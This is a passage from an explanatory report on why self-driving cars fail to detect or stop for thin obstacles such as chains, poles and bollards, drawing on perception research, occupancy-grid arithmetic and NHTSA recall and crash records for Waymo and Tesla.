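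Texture might even help a network detect some chains. Geirhos and colleagues treat a texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same everywhere, and a row of identical links comes close to that. ImageNet also has categories for chains and chain-link fences. At close range, a network that relies on texture should therefore have more trouble with a smooth painted pole than with a chain of the same thickness. Collision reports are too few and too brief to check this prediction, but researchers could test it on a track.

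Some known failures don't fit the theory. In the Fail2Drive experiments, a wall printed with a photograph of a road fooled a driving model. The photograph had both the texture and the shapes of a real road, so even a network with a human-like shape bias could have made the same mistake from a single image, though a moving driver could notice that the whole picture lies at one distance. A Waymo car with lidar also ran into a hanging chain, although lidar points contain little of the texture that these studies manipulate.

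### Tests on street scenes and thin objects

A few studies come closer to the obstacle problem because they test segmentation instead of naming a single object. Heinert and colleagues tested 23 segmentation networks, many of them trained on Cityscapes street scenes. They removed texture by spreading colours along edges but not across them. To remove shape, they divided each image into irregular cells and filled them with random pieces of the picture. The table gives the average IoU over the Cityscapes categories for two of the networks.

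| Network | Original images | Texture removed | Shape removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, convolutional | 80.2% | 17.9% | 34.6% |
| SegFormer, transformer | 81.9% | 39.2% | 40.0% |

This is probably the best evidence that networks for street scenes depend on texture. The convolutional network lost more than three-quarters of its score without texture. Some of that loss may have occurred because the networks had never trained on anything like the altered pictures. The averages also don't show how the score for poles changed.

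Shape bias and robustness were correlated more consistently here than in the experiments by Mummadi and colleagues. The correlation in Cityscapes was between 0.67 and 0.81, depending on the size of the cells. But there was almost no correlation for a filter that leaves only the fine detail in an image. Thin lines consist mostly of fine detail, so networks that are robust in general may not be the best at finding chains.

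In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks on versions of street scenes that contained only shape, only texture, only colour or some combination of these, to see what a network can learn from each cue. Neither shape nor texture was clearly more useful, and networks trained on shape and colour did surprisingly well without texture. When the researchers combined the networks pixel by pixel, the shape-trained networks were better for small objects and along object borders.

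Nearly every pixel of a chain is on its border. If the result extends to chains, shape is the most important cue for recognizing them, and a network that underused shape would lose the most accuracy on these objects. That makes the proposed explanation more credible, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks underuse shape on such objects, since networks trained on complete images can use whichever cue works best in each part of an image.

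The closest test on thin structures used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines whatever object a user points to. Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, compared SAM and two successors on objects such as wires, fences, antennas and branches. One of their measures is the share of an object's pixels that are close to its edge:

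$$\text{CPR} = \frac{|C|}{|F|}$$

Here $F$ is the set of all the object's pixels and $C$ contains those less than 5 pixels from the background, counting horizontal and vertical steps. In artificial images of branching shapes with randomly chosen textures, the rank correlation between CPR and IoU averaged −0.92. In real photographs, IoU was also lower for objects with more complicated branching or a texture similar to their background. Further training on the hardest cases did not solve the problem.

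Zhang and colleagues think that SAM mistakes dense branching structures for texture. SAM processes an image in square patches, and almost every patch of such an object contains mostly edges and little interior. *TextureSAM* argues the opposite, that SAM relies too much on shape, on the grounds that similar transformers do so when they classify images. Both could be right if SAM relies on shape for compact objects but can't when the outline is too intricate.

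It's hard to apply either account to a chain. By the definition above, any strip up to 8 pixels thick has a CPR of 1, so the example chain, about 7 pixels thick at 5 m, has the maximum score. But the researchers blame dense branching, and a single chain has no branches. IoU also penalizes errors on thin objects heavily. Zhang and colleagues checked whether thinness explains why SAM does worse on blood vessels than on roads seen from above, and concluded that it doesn't. Most importantly, they gave SAM a box around each object, and for real photographs also points on the object or its background. SAM only had to outline an object whose position was given, while a car has to find the chain first.

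A direct test would be to train several detectors that differ only in how much they rely on shape, then show them the same entrances with and without a chain. The test would vary the texture of the chain and the ground while keeping thickness and contrast the same, and compare how many chains each detector missed at an equal rate of false alarms. If the detectors that rely more on global shape missed fewer chains, that would support the explanation. Claudio Michaelis and colleagues (2019) did part of this when they tested detectors on corrupted images, including street scenes. The detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their normal performance, and training on stylised images helped substantially. But those tests corrupted the whole image and scored ordinary categories such as cars and people, so they don't show whether the same training would help a car detect a chain.

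## Detecting occupied space without naming the object

A car can stop for a ladder without identifying it, as long as it detects something solid in the space it is about to enter. Software built on this idea estimates which parts of space are occupied and, in principle, needs no list of object categories.

### Voting on each cell

Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced the occupancy grid in 1985, for robots with sonar. Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, describe a popular open-source version for three dimensions. It divides space into cubes and estimates the probability $p$ that something fills each one. A lidar pulse counts as a hit for the cell where it ends and as a miss for every cell it crosses on the way. The software stores each probability as log-odds:

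$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Combining readings then takes only addition:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \begin{cases} +0.85 & \text{for a hit} \\ -0.4 & \text{for a miss} \end{cases}$$

A cell starts at $L = 0$, which means 50%. Suppose it contains part of a chain, and three pulses reach it in turn:

| Reading | Change | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 50% |
| First pulse hits the chain | +0.85 | 0.85 | 70% |
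| Second pulse passes above it | −0.40 | 0.45 | 61% |
| Third pulse passes above it | −0.40 | 0.05 | 51% |

With a threshold of 50%, the cell still barely counts as full. One more miss lowers its occupancy probability to 41%, and the chain disappears from the map. Every pulse gave an accurate distance, but the cell is much bigger than the chain, so most pulses that cross the cell miss the chain and hit something further away.

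OctoMap keeps the log-odds between −2 and 3.5 so that the map can adapt when things move. A cell at the lower limit needs three hits in a row to become full, and one at the upper limit needs nine misses to become empty.

In the long run, a cell stays full only if hits make up at least $0.4/(0.85+0.4)$, or 32%, of its readings. A chain 2 cm thick blocks only about 7% of the pulses that cross a 30 cm cell. For the chain to block 32%, the cells would have to be at most about 6 cm wide.

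In *Avoiding dynamic small obstacles with onboard sensing and computating on aerial robots* (2021), a bar 2 cm thick was obvious in the lidar points but missing from a grid of 30 cm cells, except near the arm that held it. Shrinking the cells to 20, 10 or 5 cm didn't make detection reliable. With 5 cm cells, the bar should block about 40% of the pulses through a cell, which leaves little margin, and a moving bar exits each cell before many hits build up.

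Hornung and colleagues found a similar problem with floors. Pulses that skim a flat surface pass through cells that earlier pulses hit, which leaves holes in the map. To fix this, the team treated a whole lidar sweep as one reading, in which a single hit in a cell overrides any number of misses. The chain then needs a hit in about a third of the sweeps instead of a third of the pulses.

Whether the cell stays marked as occupied depends on the lidar. In the earlier example of a level chain 30 m away, beams with no width would hit the chain at 11% of its possible heights, and realistic beams would touch it at 43%. If those figures also hold from sweep to sweep as the car moves, an 11% hit rate would clear the cell, but a 43% rate would keep it occupied if the lidar registers even faint echoes.

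Other programs do without this rule. *A Robust, Task-Agnostic and Fully-Scalable Voxel Mapping System for Large Scale Environments* (2024) describes one that adds up all the hits and misses:

$$\Delta L = n_{\text{hit}}\,l_{\text{hit}} + n_{\text{miss}}\,l_{\text{miss}}$$

With OctoMap's weights, one hit and 14 misses would change the log-odds by −4.75, more than enough to empty any cell.

If a cell stays marked as occupied, the object's thinness no longer matters. *OA-MPPI* (2026), which still uses this kind of grid, widens every occupied cell by the drone's radius before checking for collisions, so a single occupied cell can block the drone's path. The grid also distinguishes free cells from those that no pulse has reached yet.

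### Predicting occupancy with a network

A car with only cameras has no pulses to count, so a network has to estimate which cells are full. Tesla presented a network of this kind in 2022. Zhang, Duan and colleagues have published two systems that show the usual steps, in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) and *ProOOD* (2026).

1. An image network turns the camera picture into a map of features, which is coarser than the picture.
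2. The software lifts these features into three dimensions. It calculates where each cell would appear in the picture and copies the features from that position into the cell.
3. A second network compares neighbouring cells and fills in the parts of the scene that the camera can't see.
4. For each cell, the network outputs a score for "empty" and for each category, such as road, car or pole.

For a cell centred $x$ metres to the right of the camera, $y$ metres below it and $z$ metres ahead, the position in the second step is

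$$u = f\,\frac{x}{z} + u_0, \qquad v = f\,\frac{y}{z} + v_0$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(u_0, v_0)$ is the centre of the picture. All the cells along one line of sight get the same features, so the copying doesn't reveal which of them is full. Many systems therefore estimate a depth map first and give priority to cells at the estimated distance. If the depth map puts the chain's pixels on the tarmac behind it, nothing supports the cell that really contains the chain.

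*ProOOD* calls its reliance on depth estimates a critical limitation. *AdaOcc* (2026), which describes an indoor system, also reports that its depth estimates can fail on thin structures and reflective surfaces.

The fixed list of categories can cause missed obstacles again in the fourth step. Suppose the network gives a cell on an unfamiliar object a 40% probability for "empty", 25% for "motorcycle", 20% for "fence" and 15% for "car". These figures put the chance that the cell is occupied at 60%, but software that picks the most likely label marks it as empty. Both of the team's systems choose labels this way. Adding the probabilities of all the object categories before comparing the total with "empty" would avoid the error.

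### Cells that are too coarse, labels that miss the chain

*An Instance-Centric Panoptic Occupancy Prediction Benchmark for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, E and colleagues, 2026) lists the cell sizes of the main benchmarks. The last column shows how much of a cell's width a 2 cm chain would fill.

| Benchmark | Cell width | Share filled by the chain |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 0.2 m | 10% |
| Occ3D-nuScenes | 0.4 m | 5% |
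| SurroundOcc | 0.5 m | 4% |
| CarlaOcc, simulated | 0.05 m | 40% |

The network has little evidence for marking a coarse cell as full, although a car that did mark a 40 cm cube as full would stop for it. Finer cells take more computation, because halving their width multiplies their number by eight. The region that SemanticKITTI covers contains about 2.1 million cells at 0.2 m and would contain 134 million at 0.05 m. To save computation, one version of ProOOD lifts its features into cells 0.4 m wide, twice the width of those it is scored on.

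The training labels usually come from lidar, so they have the same difficulties with thin objects. *Humanoid-OmniOcc* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which merges many scans, removes noise and outliers, and marks every cell that contains a point as full. It then traces rays from the sensor to separate free cells from hidden ones. If the noise filter has deleted the chain's points, the rays pass through its cells, and the label is "free" instead of "unknown". Training would then penalise a network that correctly marked those cells as full. The same can happen with glass.

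Feng and colleagues say that labels made from lidar inevitably miss thin and transparent structures, and that networks trained on them tend to tolerate or even copy the gaps. Scoring against these labels can also understate how good a network is. According to *QueryOcc* (2025), the 0.4 m cells of Occ3D thicken the outlines of objects and remove fine detail, so a network that predicts a pole's shape more sharply does not score higher. *LighTROcc* (2026) shows physically reasonable predictions that were counted as false alarms because the lidar labels were too sparse.

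Manual checks may not reveal these gaps. *RadarGSOcc* (2026), which describes a radar-based system, reports that 91.8% of the labels were correct in a manual check of 525 cells. These cells were chosen at random from only those labelled as full, so the check could not find an object that the labels had missed.

*LighTROcc* fills the gaps in the lidar labels by adding 3D models of objects. Feng and colleagues instead build their labels entirely from the 3D models in a driving simulator, so a thin object can't be missed between scans. The simulator's depth images left out glass and recorded the distance to whatever was behind it, so the researchers traced rays to the glass and kept the shorter of the two distances.

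### Results for thin and unfamiliar objects

On the SemanticKITTI test set, the best version of ProOOD has an IoU of 46.75% for separating full cells from empty ones. Averaged over the 19 categories, its IoU is only 18.12%. Scores for individual categories vary enormously:

| Category | Share of full cells | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 15.30% | 66.2% |
| Vegetation | 39.30% | 28.4% |
| Building | 14.10% | 27.7% |
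| Car | 3.92% | 27.6% |
| Fence | 3.90% | 21.3% |
| Pole | 0.29% | 9.6% |
| Traffic sign | 0.08% | 9.5% |
| Bicycle | 0.03% | 4.1% |
| Person | 0.07% | 2.5% |

Roads, pavements, buildings, vegetation and other terrain make up 89% of the occupied cells. A network could miss every pole and still miss less than a third of one percent of all occupied cells. The figure for poles exaggerates the danger, because a pole one cell wide scores zero if the network places it one cell to the side, although a car would probably still avoid it.

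These figures are by category, which only roughly reflects size, but other benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *RadarGSOcc*, traffic cones, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles each account for less than 0.1% of all cells, and every method tested had an IoU close to zero on them. The method in *From Binary to Semantic* (2025) outperformed competing methods overall but did worse on bicycles, motorcycles and traffic cones than methods that combine cameras with lidar. The paper attributes this to the method's 0.2 m cells.

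Scores from benchmarks with different cell sizes are hard to compare because larger cells make the task easier. *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D-3D Learning* (2026) reports that increasing the cell width from 0.05 to 0.20 m raised the IoU for occupied versus empty space from 20.24% to 41.18%. Choosing a cell size by this score would therefore favor larger cells, which are worse at showing thin objects.

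For unfamiliar objects, Zhang, Duan and colleagues made a test set called VAA-KITTI. They used an image generator to add objects of 26 kinds, such as animals and furniture, to 500 street photographs, and estimated which cells each object would fill. A second set, VAA-STU, has 578 images of real objects. Each cell gets an anomaly score, and a detection counts if it lies within a set distance of the object. The results are for ProOOD built on an earlier network, SGN:

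| Test set | Average precision, within 0.8 m | Within 1.0 m | Within 1.2 m | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI, generated objects | 27.86% | 43.55% | 62.65% | 64.31% |
| VAA-STU, real objects | 7.98% | 14.54% | 24.21% | 62.11% |

These AUROC scores are not much better than guessing, and precision is much lower for real objects than for generated ones. Part of that drop may come from the change of camera, because the researchers didn't retrain the network for VAA-STU.

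Both systems give the lowest possible anomaly score to any cell that the network predicts to be empty. They therefore can't flag an unfamiliar object if the network predicts that all of its cells are empty, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a typical failure with small objects. In the 2025 system, dropping this rule raised AUROC on VAA-KITTI from 65.50% to 76.59%. But it cut average precision within 1.2 m from 31.83% to 14.86%, because the system then also flagged empty space where the network was uncertain.

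Mislabelling an object matters less for avoiding a collision than marking its space as empty. Zhang and colleagues' network labelled a box on a road as a motorcycle, but a planner would probably still avoid it, as with the chair labelled "other-vehicle". It would be more useful to know the share of unfamiliar objects for which a network marks at least one cell as occupied, whatever the label, but none of these scores measures this.

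### Braking for things that are not solid

Many things that occupy space are harmless to drive through. Exhaust in cold air, spray from a lorry, falling leaves and plastic bags can all reflect lidar pulses and appear in camera images. A car relying on a grid that records only whether something is there would brake for all of them. Categories are still useful because a car that recognises a plastic bag can keep driving.

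Needless braking is dangerous when someone is following closely. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.25 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the car in front needs a gap of about 39 m. A driver one second behind has only 31 m.

The threshold determines how often this happens. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that over a long distance a car meets 10 solid obstacles in its path and 2,000 harmless things, and brakes whenever the estimated probability of a solid obstacle exceeds the threshold.

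| Threshold | Solid obstacles missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 |

If one missed obstacle is as bad as $k$ needless stops, the total cost is

$$C = \text{needless stops} + k \times \text{missed obstacles}$$

With $k = 200$, the three thresholds have losses of 420, 200 and 410, so the middle one is best. The lowest threshold is best if $k$ is 1,000, and the highest is best if $k$ is 20. Even at the middle threshold, about 91% of the stops are needless, because harmless things are so much more common than harmful ones.

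The right value of $k$ depends on the situation. A sudden stop can injure people on a motorway but does almost no harm at 5 mph in a car park. A car turning slowly into an entrance should therefore stop on weak evidence of an obstacle. Avoiding needless braking would explain a missed chain there only if the software used much the same threshold at every speed.

Such braking is a real problem on the road. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months, and by that summer it had 758. That February it also began to investigate 1.7 million Honda cars over 278 similar complaints, six of which alleged collisions with minor injuries. In 2024 Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, recalled almost 1,200 robotaxis over unexpected hard braking.

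Complaints are a poor measure of how often a problem occurs, because they depend on publicity and on how many owners write in. They also leave out the benefit of automatic braking. Jessica Cicchino (2017) found that cars with collision warnings and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them. Making automatic braking less sensitive could reduce that benefit.

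### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Better sensors could in principle reduce both errors at once, but companies disagree about which sensors a car needs. Tesla relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and supporters of his approach point out that people drive by sight and that roads are designed for this. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put them on millions of cars and learn from what they record. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, has argued that every extra sensor has to be bought, calibrated and maintained.

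Another argument is that sensors can give conflicting readings. Karpathy showed in 2021 that Tesla's radar had made cars slow down under bridges because it couldn't determine how high a stationary object was. Musk wrote in 2025 that adding lidar and radar makes cars less safe because the software has to choose which sensor to use when they conflict. He said this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public a few months later.

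Waymo and other supporters of lidar answer that it measures distance directly, even in the dark, while a camera-only system has to estimate it. They also argue that different sensors fail in different circumstances. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of solid obstacles and each react to 5% of harmless things. If their errors are independent, a car that brakes when either sensor reports something misses only 0.25% of the obstacles but brakes for 9.75% of the harmless things. A car that brakes only when both report something misses 9.75% of the obstacles and brakes for 0.25% of the harmless things.

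Musk is right that conflicts between sensors need a rule, but the rule can be more flexible than accepting a detection from either sensor or requiring one from both. Radar passes through spray and exhaust much better than light does, so a strong radar echo from inside a cloud is good evidence of something solid. The case for lidar is weaker where it assumes that cameras and lidar fail independently. A thin chain is hard for both to detect, so one is less likely to make up for the other.

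The evidence on combining sensors is mixed. Adding camera images to ReinSeg, Zhang and colleagues' lidar method for unfamiliar objects, improved its results on 16 of 19 recordings. The combination still outperformed lidar alone when images were missing, corrupted or misaligned, which counts against the claim that conflicting sensors make a system worse. But the researchers found it essential to limit how much the images can change the lidar features, so the benefit depends on how the software combines the two sensors.

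Tests on complete cars are rarer. In a 2025 video, the engineer Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot through a wall printed with a picture of the road. The car also hit a dummy in fog and in heavy spray. A car with lidar stopped each time. The lidar's manufacturer had supplied that car, and Autopilot was older than Tesla's most advanced software, so the comparison is weak evidence about robotaxis. But it shows that a measured distance is useful when an image is misleading.

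The needless braking doesn't settle the dispute either. Complaints about Teslas rose sharply after the company began leaving out radar in 2021, which suggests cameras alone were worse at first. But the Hondas also braked needlessly with both a camera and radar, and so did Cruise's cars, which had lidar as well.

The choice of sensors may matter less for chains than either side suggests. At parking speed, a car needs to detect the example chain from only about 5 m away, and either sensor should register it at that distance. Cars of both kinds have still hit chains at low speed, so the more likely cause is how their software handled the readings.

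## From a detected object to a decision to stop

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley. The damage was minor, but this is one of the few robotaxi collisions for which the public record shows where the software went wrong.

That record exists because manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so a recall usually means a software update, often one the company has already installed.

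### A low damage score

Waymo recalled 672 cars after the Phoenix collision. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), explains that a car could hit a pole or similar permanent object if four things were true at once:

1. The object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
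3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over.
4. Nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

The second condition implies that the sensors sampled the pole and perception registered something there, because software can't score an object it hasn't represented. The filing doesn't define the damage score, but the score presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. The software didn't treat the pole as something to avoid, but the filing doesn't specify how it classified the pole. The software may have labelled the pole correctly and given poles the wrong score, or it may have mistaken the pole for something soft, like a bush.

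A score like this lets a car drive over a plastic bag without braking. Planners commonly compare possible paths by adding up costs, for example

$$C = \sum_i P_i D_i + B$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the path hits object $i$, $D_i$ is the damage if it does, and $B$ covers everything else, such as delay or stopping in an awkward place. Waymo doesn't publish its planner, so the following numbers are made up. Suppose that pulling over to the side of the alley has a 95% chance of hitting the pole, while stopping in the middle avoids it but has a cost of 5 for blocking the way. If the pole's damage score is 100, pulling over costs 95 and the car stops in the middle. If the score is 2, pulling over costs only 1.9, and the car drives into the pole.

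A better detector wouldn't help in this example. Even if it raised the probability of a collision to 100%, pulling over would cost only 2.

The first and fourth conditions concern things that could have protected the car from its mistake. A hard road edge on the map would have kept the car away from the pole whatever the pole's score, and a rubbish bin beside the pole might have done so by accident. Most poles stand behind a kerb, so Waymo's cars could have passed thousands of wrongly scored poles without hitting any. This may be why testing didn't reveal the error.

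Waymo's remedy was new software that responds better to poles and a new map with hard edges beside them. Every affected car had both by 6 June 2024.

### Chains, before and after the update

Waymo's recall of 1,212 cars a year later, over collisions with chains and gates, is harder to interpret. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo supplied nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None caused injuries. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection", but doesn't specify which explanation applies to which collision.

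Read literally, both explanations assume that the software detected the barrier in some way. Waymo's remedy changed only the software, which suggests that the sensors were picking up most of these barriers. But the wording could also cover a chain that the software detected too late, mistook for a crack, or considered harmless.

Waymo installed the new software across its fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024, and says it made such collisions significantly less likely. But the crash reports that companies running automated cars must file with NHTSA describe at least five more collisions between Waymo cars and chains in 2025. Two were in Tempe (*Report 30270-10631* and *Report 30270-10891*), one was in Phoenix (*Report 30270-11297*, 2025), and one was in Los Angeles (*Report 30270-11239*). The fifth is the collision with a hanging chain in Austin (*Report 30270-11805*, 2025). Tesla's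 two chain collisions are in *Report 13781-11687* (2026) and *Report 13781-15399* (2026).

| Company | Month | Place | Time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | April 2025 | Tempe | 10:13 am | 2 mph |
| Waymo | April 2025 | Phoenix | 7:21 am | 5 mph |
| Waymo | May 2025 | Tempe | 3:12 am | 4 mph |
| Waymo | June 2025 | Los Angeles | 12:18 am | 7 mph |
| Waymo | September 2025 | Austin | 10:37 am | 8 mph |
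| Tesla | September 2025 | Austin | 1:25 am | 6 mph |
| Tesla | May 2026 | Dallas | 2:19 pm | 5 mph |

Neither darkness nor speed can be the whole explanation, since four of the seven collisions happened in daylight and moderate braking stops a car from 8 mph in about 2 m. At 5 mph, a tracker like Autoware's would publish more than 20 updates over the last 5 m before a chain, so one or two missed detections wouldn't cause a collision. The software must have repeatedly missed the chain or dismissed it.

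In six of the seven cases the car was turning into a car park, which might have given its forward-facing sensors less time to detect the chain. Turning can also make stopping riskier. The Tesla in Austin turned left across two oncoming lanes to reach the entrance, so stopping for the chain might have left the back of the car in the road. The report doesn't say whether this affected the planner's decision, or whether the safety monitor in the car noticed the chain. The car that hit a chain at 2 mph in Tempe may already have been braking for it, in which case it detected the chain late rather than missing it.

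Some other obstacles were stranger. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10602* describes a Waymo car in San Francisco that hit a cord draped across the street and attached to a plastic chair in the opposite lane. NHTSA's *Report 13781-11986* describes an incident involving the side mirror of a Tesla robotaxi travelling at 18 mph and the hitch of a parked trailer sticking out into the street. A detector could recognise the trailer but draw a box that leaves out the hitch.

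NHTSA closed its inquiry into Waymo in 2025. According to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, it had 367 reports by then, including 109 about crashes, one of which involved an injury. EVMagz quotes the agency as saying some of the cars hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

### Tesla's gates and short bollards

Privately owned Teslas have had similar trouble. Actually Smart Summon lets owners call a parked car to them with a phone app, which they can also use to watch the car's surroundings and stop it. NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars in January 2025 and closed it on 3 April 2026. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, with no injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, cars parked next to them and short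 bollards.

A parked car is neither thin nor unfamiliar, so those collisions need another explanation. NHTSA says that the system or the person using the app failed to detect the surroundings fully or to respond appropriately, which is as ambiguous as Waymo's filing. It also says that most incidents happened early in a session, for example when a car reversed close to an obstacle. A car that has just started moving has had little motion parallax to use. A short bollard near the bumper may also be too low for the cameras to see. A car that drove up to the bollard could have detected it from further away and stored its position, but one that starts beside it may never have had it in view.

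The stage that failed is clear in only two of the crashes, both in snowy car parks. Snow covered some or all of the forward-facing cameras, so they couldn't capture the parked cars ahead, and the software didn't detect the blockage. Four of Tesla's six updates during the inquiry addressed this problem.

The other two updates changed how the cars perceive objects. NHTSA had found one case in which a car didn't stop for a gate arm across a garage exit. In February 2025 Tesla added a more detailed occupancy network, and in November it added detections from a separate object-detection network. NHTSA doesn't explain why Tesla needed both, but one possible reason is that gates move. An occupancy network shows where the arm is now, while a system that recognises a gate can predict that the arm will come down.

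The closing document doesn't compare collision rates before and after the updates, so it isn't evidence that they worked. The Tesla robotaxi hit the chain in Dallas six months after the second update, but it's unclear whether the robotaxis used the same networks. NHTSA closed the inquiry because the incidents were minor and rare, occurring in well under 1% of the millions of sessions in which owners used the feature. The agency states that closing the inquiry is not a finding that the cars have no defect.

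### Detecting something and driving on

In August 2026, a passenger filmed a Tesla robotaxi in Austin turning into a triangular kerb extension closed to traffic by flexible plastic posts. The car had passengers aboard and nobody in the driver's seat. As Potter describes in *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, it stopped at the posts, crept forward and paused several times, then pushed through them and continued down the street.

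The car stopped in front of the posts, so perception had probably detected them. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* suggests that Tesla's mapping was at fault rather than its sensors, because the posts had been there since at least February 2024. It also notes that a remote operator may have approved the manoeuvre, in which case a person made the final mistake. The evidence is a video from inside the car, which isn't enough to determine what went wrong.

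If the software did decide by itself, it may have estimated the damage correctly. Flexible posts bend when a car hits them, so their damage score should be low. A wrong score was part of the problem with the utility pole in Phoenix, but here the car would have driven through even with the right score, because the score doesn't reflect why the posts are there. The city installed them to keep cars out, and an instruction to avoid solid objects doesn't cover cases like this.

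Waymo's recall over flooded roads is the clearest case of a car detecting a hazard and failing to stop for it. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Slowing down is a compromise between driving through a puddle and stopping for a flood, and it isn't enough in deep water. According to the filing, the defect is limited to faster roads. This may mean that the software was less likely to stop where a stationary car would endanger others, although Waymo doesn't say so.

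Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, it kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This made a bad decision less likely to have serious consequences, but it didn't change how the software responded to floodwater.

Waymo cars have also responded correctly to an object and then continued too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes one that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations NHTSA is now looking into came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

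Claims Journal also reports a collision that began when a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection and something briefly hid the officer from view. The software has to retain an instruction after it stops detecting the person who gave it. Similarly, a tracker has to retain a chain when the detector loses it for a few frames.

### Driving between the cones

A car can also enter a closed area without touching anything. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing a freeway lane and entered active construction zones. A month earlier, six others in Phoenix had driven past signs closing a ramp. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), blamed the software for wrongly prioritizing avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

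As with the chains, we can't tell from that wording which stage failed, but each half describes a different failure. If the software didn't recognise the construction zone, perception had failed to identify a row of separate cones as a barrier. If it did recognise the zone but moved over anyway to avoid something else, the planner had given the closure too little weight.

An ordinary collision test would let a vehicle drive through a line of traffic cones. US guidance allows up to 130 feet, about 40 m, between cones on a straight stretch of road with a 65 mph limit, so an accurate occupancy grid would show two small obstacles with a lot of free space between them. Drivers stay on their side of the line because they know what it means, so measuring the cones more accurately wouldn't solve the problem.

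Waymo's June update was meant to improve both recognition and response. It made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from Waymo's new recall documents, eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo is still working on a permanent remedy.

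### Miles driven and human crash rates

Despite these failures, Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers, according to researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

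But the comparison leaves out most collisions with chains. Police records usually exclude crashes on private property such as car parks, so Teoh and colleagues had to exclude them for Waymo too. They also removed incidents they didn't consider crashes, such as a gate arm coming down on a car. The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo didn't run driverless cars on them during those years. A car could do very well in this study and still be bad at detecting a chain across an entrance.

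A collision rate for chains and gates alone can be calculated but is not very informative. Teoh and colleagues list about 39.4 million driverless miles for Waymo in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. All nine collisions that Waymo added to NHTSA's list happened that year, a rate of at least one per 4.4 million miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take almost 340 years to cover that distance.

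That sounds rare, but very few of those miles include a chain. A more useful number is the share of blocked entrances at which the car fails to stop, and that depends on how many it meets:

| Barriers across the car's path | Barriers met in 39.4 million miles | Share hit, with nine collisions |
|---|---|---|
| One every 100,000 miles | 394 | 2.3% |
| One every million miles | 39 | 23% |

The first figure might be tolerable and the second would be alarming, but crash reports can't show which is closer to the truth because they leave out the chains that cars stopped for. There is no good figure for human drivers either. More than half of all US crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police, according to research cited by Teoh and colleagues, and the share must be higher for crashes in which a bumper touches a chain at 5 mph.

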